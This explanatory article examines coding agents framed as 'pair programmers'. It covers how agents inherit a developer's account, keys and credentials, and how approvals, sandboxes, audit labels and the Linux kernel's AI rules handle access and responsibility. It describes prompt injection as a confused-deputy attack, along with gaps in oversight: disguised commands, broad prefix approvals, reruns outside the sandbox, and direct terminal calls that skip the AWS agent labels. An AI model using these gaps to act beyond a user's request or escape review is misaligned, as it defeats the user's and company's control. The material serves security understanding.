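# The pair-programmer framing of coding agents as extensions of their user

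## Pair programming and the products that took its name

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands toward a goal. Many coding agents grew out of assistants that sat inside a code editor. GitHub introduced one of the best known, Copilot, to the public in 2021 as an "AI pair programmer". The phrase came from pair programming, an established practice in which two people write code together at one computer. It suggested that the software belonged beside the developer, working on the developer's task at the developer's machine.

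Much of that arrangement remained when the assistants became agents. An agent in an editor commonly runs under the developer's own account and uses the developer's credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove who is making a request. Its work is often recorded under the developer's name. People disagree about whether an agent should work this way, and part of the disagreement is about what a pair programmer was before the term was used to describe products.

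### Two people at one computer

Pair programming became widely known through Extreme Programming, a software development method that Kent Beck, Ward Cunningham and Ron Jeffries began to work out in 1996. Williams notes in *Pair Programming* that programmers had paired up sporadically for decades before that, but Extreme Programming required pairs to write all production code.

In *Strengthening the Case for Pair Programming*, Williams, Kessler and colleagues (2000) describe one partner, the driver, writing code at the keyboard while the other watches for defects, thinks of alternatives and looks things up. The two deliberately swap roles, and they "wholly share the ownership of the work product". Agile Alliance calls the second partner the navigator, expects a swap every few minutes, and warns that pairing brings no benefit unless both people stay actively engaged.

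Cunningham and Jeffries helped write the 2000 article, so it is partly advocacy, but it also reports an experiment. At the University of Utah in 1999, 13 senior students worked alone and 28 worked in pairs on the same assignments. The pairs passed between 86% and 94% of the automated tests, against 70% to 78% for the individuals. The pairs spent about 60% more programmer hours on the first assignment, but the difference later fell to as little as 15%. All 28 had said beforehand that they were interested in pairing, which may have helped. One student's account of being the navigator is more telling than the scores. While the partner typed, the student proofread every line, believing that any defect left in the code "would be my fault".

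A pair often works under one login, which makes it hard to record who wrote the code. Git, the program most teams use to keep the history of their code, puts one author's name on each saved change (a "commit") and takes that name from a setting on the machine. If Fred and Jim work together on a machine with Fred's settings, the history shows only Fred. Reilly (2015), in *Setting Up a Pairing Workstation for Chrome and Git*, describes this at a company named MetaBrite, where it was "disconcerting" to see long runs of commits under "Fred" when colleagues knew that he and Jim had built the feature together. The team had agreed to end each commit message with "Pair: Fred & Jim", but people forgot, and the line was hard to see even when they included it.

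Teams that paired a lot wrote small tools to credit both partners in git. In VMware's *Did we git pair?*, developers at the software company Pivotal call git one of many tools that do not account for pairing, and offer a script that writes both names into the author setting. Donovan built a similar tool for the payments company Square, described in *pair, a git author tool*. The makers of git-duet objected to filling a project's history with invented joint identities, since working in a pair "doesn't mean you've both lost your identity". Their tool puts one partner in git's "author" field and the other in its "committer" field. GitHub's *Commit together with co-authors* (2018) introduced a standard line at the end of a commit message to name the second person. Imperial College London's *Co-authoring git commits* (2025) recommends that line to pairs, partly because the history can serve as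 an audit trail. All of these methods require someone to enter the second name, or at least to remember to run the tool.

Reilly went further when rebuilding the MetaBrite workstation. Partners shared a desk, a screen and a single operating-system account, called "pair", and a script put both their names on each commit. But each developer had separate access to the company's code on GitHub. They each created a personal SSH key (a file used to prove one's identity to a server), protected it with a passphrase and registered it with their own GitHub account. The command to publish a change included a name, so "git push sheila" used Sheila's key.

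### From suggestion to agent

GitHub (2021) announced a technical preview of Copilot on 29 June under the title "Introducing GitHub Copilot: your AI pair programmer". GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs the site where much of the world's software is stored and shared. Copilot used the code in front of the developer to suggest a line or an entire function. It came first as an extension (an add-on program) for Microsoft's editor VS Code, and Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported that only a small group of testers had it. The developer could accept a suggestion, edit it, or ignore it and keep typing, but Copilot did not run any code itself.

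In June 2022 GitHub opened Copilot to all developers for $10 a month. GitHub said it had "specifically designed" Copilot as an editor extension so that nothing would get in the developer's way. More than 1.2 million developers had used the preview by then, and in files where Copilot was switched on, it was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python. Thomas Dohmke, GitHub's chief executive until 2025, later wrote as ashtom (2025) that the pair-programmer label was a signal of what to expect. He recalled that human pairing works only if two developers agree on how to share "the one machine, one editor, one task".

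By early 2025 Copilot also had a chat window and could edit several files at once. On 6 February GitHub previewed "agent mode", in which Copilot edits code, examines the result, corrects its own errors and continues until it finishes the subtasks. It could also infer unstated tasks that the request required. According to that announcement, Copilot suggested terminal commands and asked the user to run them. Eighteen days later, Nikolic (2025), in *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)*, listed running terminal commands and tests among the agent's own steps and called it an "autonomous peer programmer". In May GitHub (2025) brought agent mode to three more development environments and returned to the older word "pair", calling Copilot "an autonomous pair programmer".

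A second kind of agent works in the cloud instead of on the developer's machine. The developer assigns it an issue, which is a written task or bug report. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the project, for people to review. Microsoft presented this as Copilot's move "from a pair programmer to peer". GitHub's *From pair to peer programmer* compares the first kind, agent mode, to handing your computer to a teammate. The teammate types while you watch, and you "can grab the mouse". It compares the cloud agent to a teammate in another room, "with their own laptop and setup".

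Since then the number of agents per developer has grown. GitHub's *Copilot* lists Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Code, Gemini and OpenAI Codex as alternatives, and several of these run in a terminal without an editor. GitHub also has a terminal agent, Copilot CLI. At Microsoft's Build conference in June, GitHub (2026) showed a desktop app for directing several agents at once, and described a morning in which one agent investigates a production bug, another implements a feature and a third works through review comments. It also offered sandboxes, which limit an agent's access to files and networks while it runs code, either on the developer's machine or in the cloud. By 28 October, GitHub (2026) was inviting users to describe a goal and let Copilot run "as many agents as the work needs". On the same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* that agents start 40% of pull requests. The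 2022 figure was also 40%, but it counted code that a developer had accepted a piece at a time.

### How well the comparison holds

The main early critique came a year after the launch. Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?*, asked whether programming with a language model resembled web search, compilation (automatic translation of source code into a form a machine can run) or pair programming. They granted that the comparison to pair programming had some appeal, because Copilot took account of the developer's files, as a colleague would. The model could also be seen as the driver, who writes the code, and the developer as the navigator, who thinks about the design.

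That mapping fit poorly because developers, as navigators, often had to drive too. They still had to check Copilot's output statement by statement, and they switched roles from moment to moment, whereas human partners negotiate each swap. The paper cites a preliminary experiment by Imai, with 21 participants, in which programmers wrote more lines with Copilot than in a human pair but later deleted more of them. It also discusses why human pairing works when it does. Several studies attribute the benefit to partners having to justify their decisions aloud. Others attribute it to courtesy, since people are less likely to read email while a partner is waiting beside them. Copilot provided neither benefit, and Sarkar and colleagues concluded that the comparison was "relatively superficial", weaker than the ones with search and compilation.

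Some of this is out of date. An agent that edits many files, runs the tests and fixes the failures does far more of the driver's job than Copilot did in 2022, and developers can now explain their decisions in chat. But the products have moved further from pairing in another respect. Human pairing depends on two people attending to the same code at the same time, which a developer running three agents in different places cannot do. That developer hands out tasks and inspects results, which is closer to managing than to navigating.

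The comparison was also odd because human pairs tend to split up for routine work, which the critique does not mention. Williams and colleagues found that pairs often did rote and simple coding separately because that worked better, and Reilly saw no value in tying up two developers on a rote task that both knew well. Copilot was called a pair programmer, but its early strength was boilerplate, the repetitive code that every project needs, so it did much of the work that people had not bothered to pair on.

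Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, put human pairs and Copilot users side by side. They recruited 19 computer science students and assigned them at random, twelve to six human pairs without AI and seven to work alone with Copilot. Everybody had 45 minutes for the same task, which was to fill in missing functions in a password manager of about 400 lines of Python. The pairs talked to each other and the Copilot users thought aloud. The researchers then searched the recordings for "episodes" of knowledge transfer. An episode is a stretch of talk on one topic that starts when somebody needs knowledge or offers it. Each could end in one of five ways:

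| How the episode ended | What happened |
|---|---|
| Assimilation | The person understood the knowledge and took it in |
| Trust | The person accepted the contribution without fully understanding it |
| Gave up | Frustration or complexity stopped the attempt |
| Lost sight | Something else distracted the person or the pair |
| Unnecessary | The knowledge turned out not to matter |

The human pairs averaged 35 episodes a session and the Copilot users 18, which is about the same per person (17.5 and 18). The pairs' talk ranged more widely, while 84% of the Copilot episodes were about the code itself. One in eight of the pairs' episodes ended in distraction, which hardly ever happened with Copilot. Largely for that reason, a somewhat higher share of the Copilot episodes ended in success (the researchers count both assimilation and trust as success). Copilot users also learned things they had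 not asked about. Most did not know the database library and forgot the statement that saves a change, but many saw it in a suggestion and realised that their other functions needed it too.

The most important result for the pairing analogy is that Copilot users ended episodes on trust more than twice as often as the human pairs did. In many sessions they accepted suggestions with minimal scrutiny, assuming the code would work. They often skipped the navigator's job of checking the code, which the Utah student did line by line for fear of being at fault.

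Welter and colleagues' study was small, and its participants were students working on a task where mistakes had no consequences for them. One person classified the episodes, though four others checked a sample. The version of Copilot they used could only make suggestions, and participants had no practical way to ask it questions. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about agents. But agents give users more to review at once, and that is no obvious reason to expect users to read more closely.

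Other differences between a partner and a product would not show up in a 45-minute session. A human partner has their own account, their own duties to the employer, and the standing to refuse. An agent that runs in the editor under the developer's account has none of these. Even if Jim spends the afternoon at Fred's keyboard, the company can cancel Jim's key without affecting Fred's. Jim also owes it to the employer to keep its secrets and follow its security rules, whoever is typing. If Fred wants to delete a production database, Jim can refuse to help, and their manager will want to know why. A language model sometimes declines a request too, but the developer can reword the request or open a different tool without owing anyone an explanation.

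### Access, record and responsibility

Treating an agent as an extension of its user means claiming that the agent uses the user's access, that the record names the user as the one who acted, and that the user answers for what the agent does. The pairing image makes these three claims feel like a single fact because it puts the agent at the user's keyboard, in the user's session, on the user's task.

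Authorship, access and responsibility were separate matters in human pair programming. On the MetaBrite workstation, one configuration file set whose names went on a commit and another controlled whose key opened the company's code. Neither established who was responsible for the work. In Extreme Programming, both partners were responsible, regardless of who had typed. GitHub has compared coding agents both to a teammate who borrows your computer, and so has your access, and to a teammate with a separate laptop, who might not. In either case GitHub expects a person to review the result, and in June 2026 it was still telling developers that they decide "what ships".

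The first two claims tend to be true together. Computer systems generally log the account that made a request, so anyone who borrows an account is logged under its name, as Jim was when he used Fred's. The third claim instead concerns what people owe one another, and it can be true when the other two are false.

If a shop cashier charges a customer twice, the owner refunds the money and apologises, because the owner is responsible for what happens at the till. The cashier still signs in with a personal code, which does not open the safe, and the receipt carries the cashier's number. The owner's responsibility does not imply that the cashier should use the owner's code. An owner who expects to pay for mistakes has good reason to insist on separate codes, because they limit what a cashier can get wrong and show afterwards who was at the till.

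## How an agent in an editor acts under the developer's account

A coding agent usually works on a developer's computer without anyone setting up separate access for it. The operating system gives each program the access of the person who started it, so the agent can open the developer's files and use the developer's keys as soon as it starts.

### What a program inherits

Linux gives every process, or running program, a user ID, which is a number that stands for an account. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks this number when the process tries to open a file. According to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, a process that starts another one passes on copies of its user and group IDs. The kernel also checks the user ID when one process sends a signal to another, so a program can generally stop any other program the same person is running. Windows and macOS work in broadly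 the same way, although macOS also checks the individual application before letting it open certain folders.

Suppose a developer named Dana logs in and opens an editor. The editor starts a coding agent, the agent starts a shell (a program that runs typed commands), and the shell starts git. All four processes have Dana's user ID. A few programs, such as sudo, switch to another account's rights, usually after asking for a password, but ordinary programming tools do not.

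The language model usually runs on a provider's servers. It receives text and returns text, some of which is a request to use a tool, such as running a command. Software on Dana's computer, called the agent's harness, carries out the request. The harness runs under Dana's user ID, so text that the model generates in a data centre can become a command that runs with Dana's rights.

Processes also inherit environment variables, which are named pieces of text that programs use as settings. Developers often store secrets in them, such as cloud access keys, and any program started from that environment can normally read those secrets.

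One of these variables, SSH_AUTH_SOCK, gives access to SSH keys without containing a key. Many developers run ssh-agent, a small program unrelated to AI agents, so that they don't have to type a key's passphrase at every push. It keeps unlocked keys in memory and uses them on request. Other programs reach it through a socket, a local connection point whose location is stored in SSH_AUTH_SOCK. Rivoreo's *SSH-AGENT(1)*, an older copy of the manual, explains that child programs inherit this connection.

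The current manual page, *ssh-agent(1)*, warns that the agent's socket, though accessible only to the current user, is "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user". A coding agent that Dana starts runs as that same user. It cannot simply request a copy of her key from ssh-agent, but it can use ssh-agent to authenticate to a server as Dana, which is all that a push requires.

### Ambient authority

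Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, introduced the term "ambient authority" for this kind of access, which they describe as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a building without keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone entitled to enter. Their technical example is the Unix function for opening a file. The program supplies the file's name but no credential, and whether the request succeeds depends on the account the program runs under.

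With ambient authority, an agent has the same access whatever its task. If Dana asks an agent to fix one test, the kernel has no information about that request. It applies the same check whether the agent opens the test file, Dana's tax return or another project's configuration, and it allows all three.

Miller and colleagues preferred capability systems, in which a program can reach only what somebody has given it. In such a system, a reference to a file both names the file and carries permission to use it. Dana could give the agent the project folder and the test program, and it couldn't open the tax return.

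They also explain why ordinary systems do not work like this. Most systems keep a list for each resource of who may use it, and somebody has to update the lists. That is practical for people, whom an administrator can count and know, but processes appear and disappear all the time, so ordinary systems group them under user accounts. Administrators sometimes create an account for a particular program, but Miller and colleagues point out that even this does not separate one run of the program from another. An agent account would have the same limitation if a dozen sessions shared it.

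An old story describes a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file named BILL. As the story is usually told, a user without that permission told the compiler to save some output under the name BILL, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Security researchers call a program tricked into misusing its authority a "confused deputy".

Coding agents are vulnerable to a similar trick called prompt injection. An attacker puts instructions in a file or a web page, and the model follows them as if they had come from the user. This lets an attacker who has no access to Dana's computer use the agent's access. The problem is harder to fix than the compiler's. A compiler can check whether the user is allowed to write to the named file, but an agent has to read other people's text to do its job, and no check that simple separates information from instructions.

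### Extensions and plugins

Editors give extensions such as Copilot broad access. VS Code runs extensions in a separate process called the extension host. VS Code's *Extension runtime security* states that this process has the same permissions as VS Code itself. An extension can therefore read and write files, connect to the network and start other programs.

Running an extension in a separate process from the editor doesn't change its access to Dana's files and keys, because the kernel decides access by user ID and both processes have the same one. VS Code's *Extension Host* says the separation prevents extensions from slowing down the editor's start-up and from holding up or modifying its interface.

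A separate process has narrower rights only if something takes rights away from it. VS Code does this with webviews, the panels that extensions use to display web content. Trail of Bits' *Escaping misconfigured VSCode extensions* explains that a webview runs in a sandbox without the functions for reading files and running shell commands, while the extension that opened it has all of VS Code's privileges. Users asked Microsoft to add permissions for individual extensions as early as 2018.

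According to JetBrains' *Understanding plugin security*, plugins for IntelliJ IDEA and the company's other development environments (IDEs) run as part of the IDE and can read, change or delete any file that the user can. The IDE does not sandbox them or limit them with fine-grained permissions, and JetBrains compares installing a plugin to installing any other application.

Plugins are only weakly separated from one another. In the JetBrains forum thread *Understanding plug-in interactions/security*, Alex asked how to protect a plugin for supervised programming exams from interference by other plugins. Another developer, Joachim, replied that each plugin has its own class loader, the component that loads a program's code, so an independent plugin cannot ordinarily reach another's code. But all the plugins run in one Java process, so workarounds "are always possible".

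A change made by one plugin can affect the whole IDE. In June 2026, JetBrains received reports of 15 plugins in its marketplace that stole the keys developers use to access paid AI services (JetBrains, 2026). The plugins did what they advertised, such as writing tests, but when a developer entered a key in the settings and clicked "Apply", the plugin also sent a copy to the attackers' server. This required no special access because the developer had typed the key into the plugin. The plugins also replaced the component that checks certificates for secure connections, and because everything in the IDE shares a process, the replacement applied to the whole IDE.

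JetBrains recommended that developers switch to agents that use the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for structured messages between the editor and the agent. This can keep the agent's code out of the IDE's process, where it could interfere with the certificate checks. The protocol alone doesn't limit the agent's access to files and keys, because an agent that the IDE starts as a separate program still runs under the user's account.

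VS Code has recently moved its agents too. Until 2026, each editor window ran its agent in its own extension host, so closing the window stopped the agent. In August, *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions* (Lourens, Peet and Murtaugh, 2026) announced a dedicated process for agents, with Copilot's own software running as a child process. The new process is meant to keep sessions running after a window closes and let developers follow the same session from several windows or machines. Another reason for the change, given in VS Code's *Agent Host architecture*, is that busy extensions no longer hold up an agent. Only older sessions and one older harness still use the extension host, and VS Code will remove that harness in February 2027.

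None of those reasons has to do with access. An agent in VS Code usually no longer runs where extensions run, but on Dana's laptop it still runs under Dana's account. It can also now keep working after Dana closes the project.

The Agent Host can also run on another machine or in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and tools. According to VS Code's security guide, access and credentials "apply where the tools run". If Dana uses a phone to direct an agent on an office workstation, the agent has the workstation account's access, regardless of what is on the phone.

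### One task, step by step

Suppose Dana asks Copilot in VS Code to fix a failing test, push the change to GitHub and check that a service on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, is running normally. Dana works on a Linux laptop with the agent's sandbox switched off and no special arrangements for agents. The task passes through these processes:

| Step | Process | Credential | Name on the record |
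|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code and edit a file | The agent's harness | Dana's user ID | Dana, as the file's owner |
| Run the test | A shell and the test program, started by the harness | Dana's user ID, plus any secrets in the environment | Dana, in the list of running processes |
| Commit the change | Git, started from the shell | Dana's user ID; git asks for no proof of authorship | Dana, as author, from git's settings |
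| Push the commit | Git, with SSH or a credential helper | Dana's SSH key or GitHub login | Dana's GitHub account |
| Check the service | The AWS command-line program | Dana's AWS credentials | Dana's AWS role and session |

The edit leaves almost no trace of who made it. Dana still owns the file, and its modification time changes just as it would if Dana had typed the fix.

Running the test also runs whatever code the project and its libraries contain. That code has Dana's rights too, and if Dana keeps a cloud key in an environment variable, the test program can read it. The agent may not have written or even read any of this code.

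The commit is unusual because the name on it comes from git's settings, as on Fred's machine, rather than a credential. An agent could therefore change the setting to commit under its own name and still push with Dana's key, in which case GitHub would attribute the push to Dana.

GitHub requires proof of identity before it accepts a push. With SSH, the proof comes from Dana's key through ssh-agent. Otherwise, git can get a login from a credential helper, a program that stores or forwards logins so the developer does not have to type them.

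In *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, Huang (2026) found that this convenience can extend to other machines. When VS Code connects to a remote machine, it can forward the developer's git login there. Huang kept a terminal session running on such a machine between connections, as happens with long-running agents. Each time Huang reconnected with VS Code, the old session regained access to the login. Huang expects the same problem with other tools that forward credentials for convenience, including cloud command-line logins.

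For the cloud check, the command-line program looks for AWS credentials in Dana's environment or in a named profile on the laptop. These belong to a role, AWS's term for a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. AWS warns that developers often let agents use administrator roles, shared development roles or even production roles. If the role can delete the service, the agent can too, even though Dana asked only for a check.

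AWS records who did what and when in an audit log called CloudTrail. A sample entry in AWS's *CloudTrail* identifies the caller by role and session name. If Dana's whole team uses one role and the session has a generic name, the entry may not show which member made the request, let alone whether that person used an agent.

### What approval prompts change

Coding agents usually ask before they do something risky, and users see this control most. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* distinguishes approval from sandboxing. Approval determines whether an action can run without the user's confirmation, and sandboxing limits what a process can reach when it runs, but neither gives the agent an identity separate from the user's.

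VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes three permission levels for Copilot. Say the agent is about to push Dana's commit:

- Under "Manual permissions", the default, VS Code shows Dana the command and waits, unless a rule or an earlier approval already covers it.
- Under "Assisted permissions", a language model assesses the command, and Dana has to confirm it only if that model does not approve.
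- Under "Allow all", the command runs without confirmation.

A separate mode, Autopilot, also approves everything, and it goes further by answering questions that would otherwise stop the agent and continuing until the agent decides the task is complete. The Claude and Codex agents in VS Code have their own settings. Codex normally asks before it uses the internet or reaches outside the project, but the user can send those requests to an automatic reviewer or turn them off.

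Whichever setting Dana chooses, a push that goes ahead uses the same key and reaches GitHub under the same account. Someone looking at the push later could not tell from it whether Dana had read the command, a model had approved it, or nobody had checked it.

The prompt still matters because Dana can refuse it and stop the push. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* explains that Copilot's terminal agent asks for approval because "a shell command can do anything your user account can do". The prompt leaves the account's access unchanged for the next command.

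Approvals can also cover more than the user intended. In a Copilot session, Dana can approve a command once, for the session or permanently, and an approval can apply to every command that starts with a given prefix. If Dana saves an approval for "git push", it covers later pushes with other arguments, which could include one that overwrites a branch's history.

Rules that require approval also have gaps. They require confirmation but do not block a command, and Copilot can run commands that it classes as read-only, or that run inside the sandbox, before it checks the rules. VS Code may also fail to recognise a disguised command. It therefore describes automatic approval in the terminal as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

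Developers who run several agents often give each a worktree, a separate copy of the project's working files, so that the agents do not overwrite each other's changes. In VS Code, Copilot sessions in a worktree always use "Allow all", which lets the agent run commands without asking. A worktree separates only the files being edited, so without a sandbox the agent can still run commands anywhere that Dana's account can.

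Copilot's terminal agent has a firmer control, which lets a user deny it a particular command even while allowing everything else. Dana could permit every git command except "git push", review the commits and then push them by hand. The record would still name Dana, but now Dana would have made the push.

### What a sandbox changes

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can access, which approvals do not. Without one, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, those commands can reach the same files, networks and credentials as the user's account. When the sandbox is on, commands in Copilot's terminal agent can by default write to the current folder, temporary folders and a few others, but they can't reach most of Dana's home folder. They can still connect to the internet unless Dana turns that off.

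GitHub's treatment of credentials shows most clearly that an agent can act under Dana's identity without having access to Dana's logins. Commands inside the sandbox receive placeholders instead of Dana's real git and GitHub logins. A proxy (a program that passes network traffic along) replaces each placeholder with the real login when a request leaves for an approved destination. A malicious script that copied a placeholder would gain nothing useful. But the request reaches GitHub with Dana's real login, so GitHub still attributes it to Dana.

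The protection covers git and GitHub logins and any environment variables the user chooses to mask, but not secrets in credential files. If the sandbox blocks a command, Copilot may offer to rerun it outside the sandbox. If Dana approves, the command runs in the ordinary environment with access to the real secrets. In VS Code, the sandbox covers terminal commands and some server processes, while the agent's built-in file tools rely on separate permission checks. According to VS Code, the sandbox is not a "user-account boundary".

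Some developers build stronger limits themselves. In *Sandboxing coding agents*, Lee runs agents in isolated Docker Sandboxes and gives them an access token with chosen permissions instead of an SSH key for logging in to GitHub. This can prevent an agent from touching Lee's other projects. But a personal access token belongs to the account that created it, so GitHub attributes the agent's actions to Lee. Recording them under a different name requires a separate account or a mark on the request.

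### Services that mark an agent's calls

AWS now adds such a mark in some cases. It runs several servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and services. When Dana's agent sends a request through one of these servers, AWS says the server attaches two labels before passing it to the relevant AWS service. One label shows that the request came through an AWS-run MCP server, and the other shows which server it was.

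The agent keeps using Dana's existing credentials. AWS designed it this way because customers did not want to build a second set of permissions for AI, but did want the option of stricter rules for it. The labels make both possible. In one of AWS's examples, a policy lets agents read stored files but blocks deletions requested through an MCP server. If Dana's role otherwise allows deletion, Dana can still delete a file by hand. AWS's training exercise *CloudTrail* shows developers how to use the label in the audit log to separate agents' requests from people's.

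The labels are hard to fake because AWS adds them itself. A company that runs its own MCP server can attach similar tags, but AWS points out that the server's code sets them, so the company has to trust that nobody has altered that code.

The main weakness is that the labels depend on the route a request takes. An agent with access to a terminal can call AWS directly, as Dana's did in the example, and AWS acknowledges that such calls bypass the MCP server and its labels. The log entry then looks as if Dana had typed the command, and the rule against deletion does not apply. Conversely, a script that Dana wrote by hand would get the agent label if it called the MCP server.

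AWS recommends that agents go through MCP servers where possible and that companies create narrower roles for agents. A developer can select one of these roles with a single line in the agent's configuration. If the agent uses only that role, its direct calls from the terminal appear in the log under the agent's role instead of Dana's. But if Dana's own credentials are still on the laptop, a command run outside a sandbox can usually use them too.

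## The case that the agent is the developer's instrument

Labels like the ones AWS adds let a company distinguish Dana's requests from those of Dana's agent. People who hold the instrument view think this difference matters less than it seems. They see a coding agent as a tool, like a text editor, so they count whatever it does as its user's action. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, holds a version of this view, and Linux kernel developers have had to turn it into rules.

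### Who can answer for a mistake

Suppose Dana's agent deletes a customer's records. The company will want somebody to explain what happened and fix it, and the customer may want compensation. The agent is no use for any of this. *Don't Blame the Bot* (Trent, 2026) points out that nobody can fire an agent or put it in front of a regulator, and that it cannot absorb the cost of a mistake. A language model will produce an explanation if asked, but it has no job or reputation to lose if the explanation is wrong.

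The argument also applies before anything goes wrong. Expecting to defend a change gives Dana a reason to read it first. The student in the Utah pairing experiment proofread every line for much the same reason. If a change goes out under an agent's name alone, Dana has less reason to read it and can blame the agent if it fails.

Trent says the excuse "the bot did it" is increasingly common in meetings and failure reviews, and compares it with an older one, "the script ran". When a script wipes a database, it is useful to know that somebody gave it an account that could do so, while "the script ran" explains very little. Similarly, people choose an agent's goal, its tools, the data it can see and the steps that need approval, and Trent traces the agent's failures to those choices.

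This is a good argument for making a person answer for the agent, but not for letting the agent use Dana's login, and Trent doesn't use it that way. Trent wants agents to have narrow permissions, sees no need for a coding agent to have production credentials by default, and expects a company to know which identity did something and on whose authority. The excuse works only if the record names the agent instead of a person, so Dana can't use it if the record names both.

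### The Linux kernel's rules

Contributors send changes to the Linux kernel as "patches", usually by email, and the maintainers in charge of each part of the kernel decide which to accept. For about two decades, every patch has needed a "Signed-off-by" line, a commit trailer like the one GitHub introduced for naming co-authors. By adding it, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence.

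At the 2025 Maintainers Summit, a yearly meeting of about 30 invited developers, Linux kernel developer Sasha Levin pressed for a written policy on AI. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), attendees insisted that a human answer for every patch. They did not welcome purely machine-generated submissions and expected contributors to disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it. Torvalds merged the text on 10 February 2026, according to the file's history log, and it was released with Linux 7.0.

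The policy, Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, forbids AI agents to add "Signed-off-by" lines, because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the patch has four duties:

- to review all the AI-generated code
- to make sure that it meets the licensing requirements
- to add their own "Signed-off-by" line
- to take full responsibility for the contribution

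Contributors also had to disclose the tool in a second trailer, "Assisted-by", which gave the agent's name and model version. The policy's example listed Claude as the agent and Claude 3 Opus as the model. Reviewers could use this trailer to see how a contributor had made the patch, but the person named in "Signed-off-by" was still responsible for it and kept all four duties.

Those duties have stayed the same ever since, while the kernel's developers have changed the disclosure rule twice:

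| Version | How contributors disclose AI help | Who signs and takes responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | "Assisted-by", with the agent's name and model version | The human submitter |
| July 2026 | "Assisted-by: LLM" | The human submitter |
| October 2026 | No trailer, but an explanation to reviewers | The human submitter |

Christian Brauner (2026) proposed the shorter trailer in a patch on 1 July, complaining that model names gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and little information to reviewers. Other developers wanted to drop the trailer. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the kernel's stable releases, did not care about the trailer's contents but asked to keep it so reviewers would know to evaluate the patch differently from one "made only by a person". Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the documentation, found the trailer on only about 5%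 of the changes in an early test version of Linux 7.2. He thought the project should either enforce the rule or abandon it.

The summit in Prague on 8 October decided to drop the Linux kernel's rule that developers disclose AI use. By then, about 10% of changes (1,884 of 18,533) carried a disclosure, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). The maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that about 90% of contributors were using language models. He was counting people rather than patches, but the gap is still large. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash. Torvalds had predicted something like this in January, when he said that documentation would not stop people from sending poor AI-generated patches, because those people don't label them.

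Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman had also changed his mind by then. Antipov's *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ* (2026) reports that by 26 October the developers had removed the requirement from both the documentation and the program that checks patches.

Contributors should still disclose substantial AI help, but in full sentences. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, they should explain which tools they used, which parts of the patch the tools affected and how they tested the result. If a short set of prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts. They should not send a patch they cannot defend. Maintainers can ask for extra testing, give the patch a lower priority or reject it.

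The summit suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when someone finds a terrible defect, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced it. That is a fair complaint about the record, because a cover letter does not automatically become part of the code's history. But the person who signed a defective patch is responsible for it whether or not anyone knows that an agent wrote it.

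The kernel's developers also limit what an agent should do by itself. The current Linux kernel documentation tells agents that look for bugs to try to reproduce the bug, write a fix, test it, and report anything they could not do. They should then leave the result for a person to review, because "the assistant must never send anything itself". So the project that most firmly treats agents as tools tells them not to take the one step that publicly commits a developer. This is only an instruction, though, and an agent with access to Dana's email could still send the patch.

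Other projects have been stricter about the tool itself. Gentoo, which distributes a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. NetBSD, another operating system, requires written approval from its core developers before accepting them.

The kernel's experience supports some parts of the accountability argument, but gives little support to the worry that a separate name invites people to blame the machine. Contributors could name the AI in an official trailer, yet most of those who used AI seem to have left it out, some because they expected the admission to count against them. But the policy stated plainly that the human was responsible, so the trailer was never much of an excuse. People might behave differently in a company without such a rule.

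The evidence only partly supports the idea that signing makes people check the code. According to the kernel's instructions, maintainers "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". Antipov reports that Torvalds worries most about people who send fixes for parts of the kernel they do not know and have no plans to stay involved. They sign the same statement as regular contributors but have much less to lose, because a regular contributor who signs bad code loses standing with people they will soon need again.

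Even a careful expert can miss bugs. Few people know the kernel better than Torvalds, who in October posted ten patches meant to stop many processors from slowing each other down when they read the same file. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and that he ran the benchmarks himself. Other reviewers then found a race condition he had missed, a bug that appears only when operations happen in an unlucky order.

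### One person in two roles

GitLab, which hosts code as GitHub does, credits an agent's work to the person who started the agent because it holds that, for compliance purposes, prompting an AI system "is equivalent to writing the code yourself". An agent that finishes a task on the platform opens a merge request, GitLab's term for a pull request. The agent makes its commits through a service account (an account that belongs to a program, not a person), using a token that also identifies the person who started it. But according to GitLab's *Composite identity*, that person is the author of the merge request.

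The rule protects the separation of duties, a control under which nobody can both write a change and approve it for release, so that a second person sees the change before it can do damage. GitLab lists several frameworks that typically require this control, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on company accounts) and ISO 27001 (a security standard).

Suppose Dana asks an agent to change the code that issues refunds, and GitLab names the agent as the author:

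1. Dana writes the prompt. The agent writes the code and opens the merge request.
2. The company does not let authors approve their own changes. Dana is not the author, so Dana can approve this one.
3. Dana approves it, and the record shows an author and an independent reviewer.

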